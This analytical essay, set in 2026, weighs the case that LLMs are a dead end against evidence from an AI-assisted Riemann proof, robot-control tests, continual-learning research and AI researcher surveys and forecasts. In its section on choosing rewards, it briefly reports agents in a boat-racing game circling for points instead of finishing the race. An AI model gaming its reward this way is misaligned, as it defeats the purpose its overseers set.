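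On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on the formula's error. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

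Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library then had to establish: that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they finished within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

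These results refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat or reshuffle what people have already written. Critics have called LLMs "stochastic parrots" since 2021, a phrase Aaronson (2026) mocked in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. LLMs can help establish important truths that nobody knew, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer.

### How much did the checker do?

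Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to generalise from it. The first is that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Marcus is probably right about this proof. But Torres relays *Quanta*'s report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so new mathematics doesn't always need an expert guide.

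Marcus also argues that the proof depended heavily on symbolic tools. Lean is the kind of rule-based program he has long recommended, and its library, mathlib, contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years. This is a fair point against anyone who says that a neural network needs no other tools. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps, and a person or another program still has to think of them. Lean and mathlib had existed for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the part of the system that changed in 2026 was the LLM. The result therefore supports Marcus's preference for hybrid systems, but it is also strong evidence against the idea that LLMs are the wrong basis for them.

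Marcus's strongest argument is that few other subjects have an automatic checker like Lean, and that lack also limits reinforcement learning. He says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little else. The comparison suits the method better than the model, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions.

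Some people who are alarmed by the proof draw much the same boundary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that the methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He thinks this category includes AI research, which would make it large enough to change everything. Williams thinks models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

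Whether Claude found a new idea is less clear than whether it helped to find a proof. Two days after the announcement, Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept, but it was too early to tell because nobody had yet understood the argument. The written version is about 60,000 pages long. Marcus repeats Alpöge's earlier figure of over 250,000, which Alpöge later admitted was a joke. One number theorist told *Quanta* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which might mean a new synthesis or only an enormous recombination. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a proof would have to create new mathematics or connect areas that nobody had connected before. If Tao was right, the proof contains something new that mathematicians have yet to identify.

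De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so an unintelligible one isn't fully a proof. Mathematicians do want explanations, and extracting one from this proof may take years. But the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not anyone understands why, and before November nobody knew it was true.

Another objection is about the kind of creativity that leads to new theories of nature. IT之家 reports that Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks LLMs lack the creative leap of human genius and that an AI system should build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas. The proofs don't answer this objection, because Alpöge and Claude worked on a question that Riemann had already asked.

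### A language model in a robot's body

LeCun's objection is about the physical world, and new evidence on that also appeared in 2026. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose LLMs on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

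GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

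Simulated physics can be forgiving, so tests with real machines matter more. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had models control real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks systems across many robot tests, puts LLMs first and second, ahead of every model designed to control robots. It also reports that robots remain slow and that most real-robot tasks are unsolved.

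In July 2026 LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). These results make that claim much harder to defend for robotics, where purpose-built systems should have had the advantage. They don't refute his narrower claim about training on text alone, because these models also process images and were trained on many tasks through reinforcement learning. The failures also partly fit his view. The models did best when they could work out an answer and then carry it out with a few precise movements, and worst with slippery dishes and soft clothes, which require feeling how an object will behave. But success on real robots doubled in two months, so it would be risky to call any of these tasks permanently out of reach.

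Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that LeCun replied to the Riemann proof by saying that an AI which still can't drive is an odd kind of superintelligence. His reply leaves out how the best self-driving systems learned. Waymo's cars don't run on an LLM, and their software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. The Transformer writer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice. People still learn physical skills from far less experience than any AI system needs, but this counts against today's deep learning in general at least as much as against language models.

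## Can a model that stops learning after training match one that learns from experience?

An LLM's parameters stay fixed after release, however many people use it. Some critics consider this a bigger problem than anything missing from the training data. An LLM trained on text, images and video might still be unable to learn as animals do, by trying something, seeing what happens and behaving differently next time.

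### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end, even though he wrote "The Bitter Lesson". In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said that LLMs learn what a person did in a given situation, so they can predict what people would say but not the consequences of their own actions.

Sutton's deeper point is that a system needs a goal to learn while it works, because otherwise it can't tell whether it did the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings more reward. A model that imitates text has no such standard, because after training nobody tells it what it should have said. Sutton therefore rejects the common view that pretraining supplies prior knowledge for later experience to build on. In his view, prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, which is no use to a system that can't check it.

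Patel objected that laboratories already give LLMs goals, and that one model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas a system has to act in the world to learn how it responds. That difference is real, but the complaint that LLMs lack goals applies mainly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a coding agent runs its program, observes when it fails and receives a reward when the tests pass.

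Patel returned to the argument a week later in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he said that imitation is just reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. This is partly right, because in both cases the model makes a guess, gets a score and changes. But in pretraining the guess never affects what text comes next, so the model learns nothing about the consequences of its own actions, which is what Sutton cares about.

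They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants learn by trying things, since nobody can show a baby which muscles to move. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that Arctic hunters have to copy their elders because no individual could work out how to catch and prepare a seal. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to the learning that people share with squirrels. Even if the addition is small, it includes most of what companies pay office workers to do, so an AI system could be very valuable without first matching animals' ability to learn from experience.

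### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, had already described an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They shared the worry that good human data was running out, and added that text can't contain discoveries nobody has made. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would need experiments to find out that this was wrong.

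They proposed agents that have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. These agents would act through computers, instruments or robots and learn from measured results. They could also develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human language.

Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton would expect most of the proofs to come from experience. But because AlphaProof started from human proofs, it is also a good example of combining human data with experience, which Sutton later dismissed in the interview.

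Choosing the rewards is the hard part. If experts rate an agent's proposals in advance, the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead use outcomes, such as exam results for a tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. A second network would combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal, and adjust the mix when the user was dissatisfied. Something like this will be necessary, because agents exploit badly chosen rewards. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

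Outcomes can also take years to arrive. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent learns a value function $V$, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation, and after each step it calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the step, $r$ is any reward received during the step, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a founder's company will be worth 100 if it succeeds, and a new contract raises the chance of success from 5% to 8%. Ignoring the discount, $\delta$ is +3, so the founder can learn from the contract years before selling the company. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for LLMs, the model learns nothing until it has finished its answer.

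### Fifty hours or 200 million miles

Ilya Sutskever made a related criticism two months after Sutton, in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, then brought back the first when he complained about the second.

Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said LLMs are like an extreme version of the first, partly because researchers choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought the field had returned to an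 "age of research", though with much bigger computers. The 2026 record fits this fairly well, since better methods probably explain more of the progress than bigger training runs do. But Sutskever declined to say what principle he thought was missing, so nobody can test that part of his view.

Driving illustrates the gap in efficiency. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the Transformer writer's 50 hours of practice come to 1,500 miles. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 130,000 times that distance.

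This figure exaggerates the gap in several ways. Waymo drove many of those miles carrying passengers, long after its cars could have passed a driving test. It also has to meet a higher standard of safety than a new driver. And at LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, a sixteen-year-old learner has already spent about 64,000 hours seeing and moving, so driving lessons add less than 0.1%. On this view, pretraining corresponds to childhood, and the fair comparison is with how much practice a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill.

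Evolution may have helped too. Sutskever thinks it gave people a lot of built-in ability in vision and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, though he had seen little outside his parents' house. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, so he argues that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they must have a better way of learning than models do.

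This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a new skill can draw on old abilities. A programmer uses language, planning and a sense of how objects relate, all much older than computers. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may be better than machines only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". A machine might be better at learning protein folding, for example.

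LLMs can also learn some new skills from very little practice. In the simulated humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most of the new scenes after five practice attempts at each task. That is much closer to a learner driver's experience than 200 million miles is. We don't know how well the model would have done without practice.

### What a model with fixed parameters can still learn

Defenders of LLMs often reply that a system can learn without changing its parameters. A model can use anything in its context (the text it is currently processing), including its own earlier mistakes. Over longer periods, the surrounding software can save notes, reusable code and records of past work. A reply to the LessWrong forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system rather than the LLM itself. Silver and Sutton seem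 to allow this, since a footnote in their essay counts adaptation in context as learning from experience.

An agent that processes 200,000 tokens an hour fills a million-token context in five hours, after which the system has to summarise or discard older material. In 2026, several groups measured how well current systems keep what matters.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave models series of related problems with a hidden pattern to discover. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats, and scores higher the fewer trial queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system once with its memory intact and once with a fresh start for every question, then calculated

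$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in each condition and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. If a system scores 0.40 with fresh starts and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. This stops a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it was good to begin with.

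| Model | Gain with the full history in context | Gain with the model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Sonnet's 25.4% was the best result of any system. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping everything in context works better than purpose-built memory. That was usually true, but one memory program, Mem0, matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with notes. Models often clung to wrong early beliefs even when feedback contradicted them. The gains are real but modest. (Nobody could score 100% on most of these tasks, because a learner has to do badly for a while first.)

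When agents did machine-learning research, experience improved their speed more than the quality of their final results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related modelling problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their history scored an average of 24 points out of 100 higher than agents that started fresh. By the deadline the gap was only 1.2 points, and just two of the five were still ahead. Part of the early lead probably came from knowing how to set up the work, since Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution nine minutes sooner with its history. Half an hour may also have been long enough for a fresh agent to catch up. But when the researchers gave agents relevant lessons from earlier tasks, the agents searched differently without reliably getting better results.

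*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers more realistic work. Over 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job, and an agent had to pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. We can't tell from these scores how much the system's experience helped, because an agent that learned nothing but passed 76% of the assignments it reached would pass about 47% of the total and finish 25% of the tasks. To find out, we would need a run in which the agent starts each assignment fresh.

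None of these three studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current systems may do better.

### Changing the parameters without erasing the rest

Sutton's position had become easier to reconcile with LLMs by 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge. Javed, his former student and co-founder, said that laboratories could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was about stopping there. They think agents must keep learning because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so no training set can include every client, machine and colleague that a particular agent will meet.

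Developers can keep a model learning by retraining it on users' data. Cursor, which makes programming software, does this with the model that completes code as people type. But Javed objects that such an update averages over thousands of people, while a user may want to teach something specific to a private copy of the model. Updating a whole model on one person's example damages what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

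Forgetting turns out to depend heavily on the training method. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting even when both methods taught the new task equally well. The amount of forgetting closely followed one quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

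This is the average distance between the answers of the original model $\pi_0$ and the retrained model $\pi$ on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$. If the original model gives two answers equal chances, the distance is 0.02 when the retrained model splits them 60–40 and 0.51 when it splits them 90–10.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to the model learning from its own answers. The model was already fairly likely to give these answers, so training needn't change it much, whereas imitation can force it towards answers it would almost never have given.

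This also suggests a less demanding remedy, which is to replay a small amount of earlier material, paired with the model's own answers, during new training. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation on a series of tasks lowered its scores on the earlier ones by 13.9 points. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replay reduced the fall to 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and 2.29 points with 1%. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting even without replay in large robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another. It attributes this partly to the training method and partly to the size of the pretrained models. If that holds more widely, pretraining makes later learning easier, contrary to what Sutton said in 2025.

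However, reinforcement learning struggles to add new knowledge for the same reason that it preserves old knowledge. A model will practically never guess the name of a new client, so rewards can't teach it that name. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes a way to add new knowledge. In a "sleep" phase, the model first transfers what it has learned in context into longer-lasting parameters, then trains on material it generates itself. The method improved results in tests of long documents, new facts and continual learning. It is still research, though, and Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes deployed LLMs as "largely static".

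Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His method gives every parameter its own learned rate of change, so that most barely move when a new example arrives, and regularly adds new random units to the network. Javed doubts that anyone could add this to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn those rates from the start. Sutton and Javed hope to have a much better version working within a couple of years, so for now there is stronger evidence that LLMs can retain old skills than that Sutton's replacement would work at the scale of LLMs.

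### What would settle the question?

A decisive test would put three kinds of system into the same unfamiliar job for months: an LLM with fixed parameters and the best available notes, an LLM that also updates its parameters, and an agent that had never trained on human text. Each would get the same computing budget, and human newcomers would do the job too.

The job would need rules that nobody could know in advance, feedback that reveals them gradually, and a change of rules partway through. Asawa and colleagues' tasks already have these features, but each lasts for only tens of problems. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock that lets unmodified agents work through simulated days or weeks, so a much longer version is practical. To separate learning from initial ability, the testers would also run a copy of each system that started fresh every day. They would regularly retest old skills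 to check for forgetting.

If the LLM with fixed parameters kept improving as fast as the people, Sutton would be wrong that learning has to change the parameters. If it levelled off while the updated LLM kept improving, he would be right about continual learning but wrong that LLMs are a dead end. His strongest claim would hold only if the agent without human text eventually overtook both LLMs.

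## What do AI researchers as a group believe, and how good were their forecasts?

Until somebody runs such a test, researchers have to judge from weaker evidence, as they have in several surveys. Most respondents doubted that scaling alone would lead to human-level AI, but they could still have expected LLMs to keep improving. When researchers forecast how soon AI would reach particular goals, they mostly predicted dates that were too late.

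### What language researchers thought in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. Only 17% agreed with a statement close to the sufficiency claim, that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient" to solve any important practical problem in NLP, given the computing and data that could exist this century.

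Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Their average guess of 47% was an overestimate, and the gap between predicted and actual agreement was the largest in the survey. They underestimated how many would agree that the field "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models", guessing 58% on average when 72% agreed.

The method exaggerates such gaps a little. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the analysis counted each range as its midpoint. Respondents who guessed blindly would pull the average towards 50%, which could explain much of the gap between 58% and 72%, but not the one between 47% and 17%. More than nine in ten respondents would have had to guess blindly to produce an average of 47%, even if all the rest had picked the lowest range.

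In the same survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most mental work. So at least about 40% of respondents must have seen large models as progress towards AGI without believing that scaling would solve every problem in their field.

The 72% of respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale are evidence against the priority claim, at least as a policy for academic NLP. They also tended to think that private firms had too much influence on the field, so they may have answered partly out of frustration about who could afford the research. We also can't tell from their answers what they would have done with a company's budget.

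### Where the 76% comes from

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published the best-known figure in March 2025, from a survey of its community that received 475 responses. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

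Press coverage overstated this result. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reported it under a headline that called the industry's spending a dead end. But the 76% doesn't show that most researchers had given up on LLMs. A respondent who expects AGI to need continual learning, for example, would answer "very unlikely" but might still expect an LLM to be the largest part of the finished system. The same respondent could also think that LLMs will improve for another decade and deserve most of the money in the meantime.

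The question is broader than the headline because "current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, but it is also narrower because it asks only about scaling those approaches up. A person who gave the majority answer could still have predicted the gains of 2026, which came from larger efforts combined with better methods.

A less famous result from the same survey is worse for LLMs. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, an AI system would need to reason as well as a person. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least half, and the other 38.2% said a quarter or less. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* took this to mean that most members wanted "a heavy dose" of older AI, which is close to what Marcus recommends.

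However, respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 79% of those said it was relevant to their own research, so the 61.8% represents about 160 people, many of them specialists in the subject. The meaning of half a system is also unclear. When Claude writes a proof and the Lean program checks it, Lean could count as half the system or as a minor part. If turnout for the AGI question was similar to that for other topics (31% for robots and embodiment, 55% for reasoning), the 76% is based on between 150 and 260 answers.

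### Inevitable, but when?

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much bigger survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They found that 51% agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question mentioned no date or method, so it tested none of the three claims about LLMs, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the 76%. Someone could believe that AGI is inevitable by 2200, using ideas that nobody has had yet.

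In other surveys, researchers predict dates. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly identical questions, according to its *FAQ*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2023 the median date was 2047. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. Researchers asked when every occupation would be fully automated gave much later dates, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

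The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly asks the same computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers for forecasts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

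The 2050 figure is the date by which experts gave AGI even odds, assuming it arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (half of 80%), though people may quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI more likely than not. On the same assumption, the experts put the 75% point at 2065, so by rough interpolation their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

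All these questions allow for any route to AGI. The answers show how fast researchers expect AI as a whole to advance, so they are relevant to the continuation claim only if most of that progress comes from LLMs.

### Who answered?

Few of the people invited to these surveys took part. Michael and colleagues based their results on 327 people, about 5% of those who had published enough NLP papers to qualify. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3% of the 99,516 people they wrote to. They report a higher response rate, 7.6%, because they count everyone who opened the survey.

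A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions are related to whether they respond. If those who doubted scaling were twice as likely as others to answer AAAI's question, the true share of doubters would be 61%, still a clear majority. It would fall to half only if doubters were more than three times as likely to answer. The 17% in the NLP survey would be consistent with an even split only if believers in scaling were about a fifth as likely to respond as everyone else. Biases that large are possible but would be surprising.

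AI Impacts tried to reduce such bias by writing to every author it could find, keeping the invitation vague about the survey's topic, and paying people to take part. It also compared those who responded with those who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI sooner, so the published dates may be slightly later than a representative sample would have given.

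A bigger problem is that most respondents were academics. They made up 73% of the NLP sample and 67% of the AAAI sample, and 77% of the 2024 respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Opinions in academia and industry can differ a lot. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics said that private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to what people inside the leading laboratories think.

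O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting surveys altogether because, in their view, the surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough estimates, but replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

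### Mostly too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and a good rule would have been to expect in six to eighteen months what they promised in six.

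The worst miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer, in a survey of over 1,000 researchers, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later. (The group shows most questions to between 5% and 50% of its respondents, so the median may rest on a few hundred people or fewer.)

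LEAP's experts came only slightly closer a year later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance had been the same every year, that would have meant about 7% by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027 and calls the estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who got it right. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

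Todd did no better on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts about software and revenue had a more mixed record. In the table, the forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the combined revenue forecast comes from Todd. The last three rows come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario they had helped to write.

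| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
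| SWE-bench Verified | Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The AI 2027 scenario | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | The AI 2027 scenario | $18 billion in 2025 | about $20 billion |

The first row exaggerates the experts' error. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers. Still, the median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030.

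The experts' forecasts differed from the trend by more than the second row shows. They gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The record at that success rate was one and a half hours when the survey opened, so their forecast implied a doubling every year and a half to two years. METR's horizon at 50% success had been doubling every three months since 2024. The experts were in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown, but the record doubled before the survey closed.

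These misses count against the forecasters, but less than their number suggests. Something with a 7% chance happens about one time in fourteen, so a surprise in mathematics could be bad luck. Several misses in the same direction are harder to put down to luck, but they aren't independent, because a single mistake about the overall pace of AI would throw off forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd's review also covers one unusually fast period, and the clearest misses it found are in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

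### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions by comparing how fast each measure was moving with its pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026 and, according to a preliminary update, about 75% by July.

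These percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight, whereas the median over individual predictions was already 84% in February. Progress on long software tasks was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because an error in the scenario's published graph made it differ from the model behind it. The forecasters are also grading their own work, though they have published the full list of predictions for others to check.

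At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and staff to slow, which would push those events back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Although progress was slower than it predicted, AI 2027 was still one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. But its most dramatic predictions are about the effects of AI doing AI research, and the 2025 results hardly test those.

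Other bold forecasts did much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions, and by August 2026 it had settled five. The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman had said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei had said AI would write 90% of code. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

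The AI Forecast Ledger's success rate of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders expected progress only slightly too soon. This is partly because the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss by its deadline. It counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd would count it as a small error.

Accuracy also depended on what was being forecast. Hinton predicted that software would become better than radiologists and that hospitals would then need fewer of them, and his grade depends on the second claim. Three of the four misses concerned what people would do with AI at work, which depends on managers, customers and regulators as well as on the models. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The usual complaint that AI forecasts are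 hype therefore has some truth for forecasts about jobs but very little for those about test scores.

### Why the experts were late

One of the reasons Todd gives for his own errors probably applies to many other forecasters. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

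His other mistake was to think in percentage points. Scores on a hard test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. On the lower part of the curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while doubling the score each year gives 32%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

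These failed forecasts mostly concern the continuation claim. Researchers who expected slow progress were wrong about what LLMs would do in the next year or two, but they could still be right that scaling current methods won't be enough for AGI. That prediction had no deadline, so it can't be scored yet. Their record does weaken the case for deferring to them, since judging that a method will fall short also depends on knowing how far it can go.

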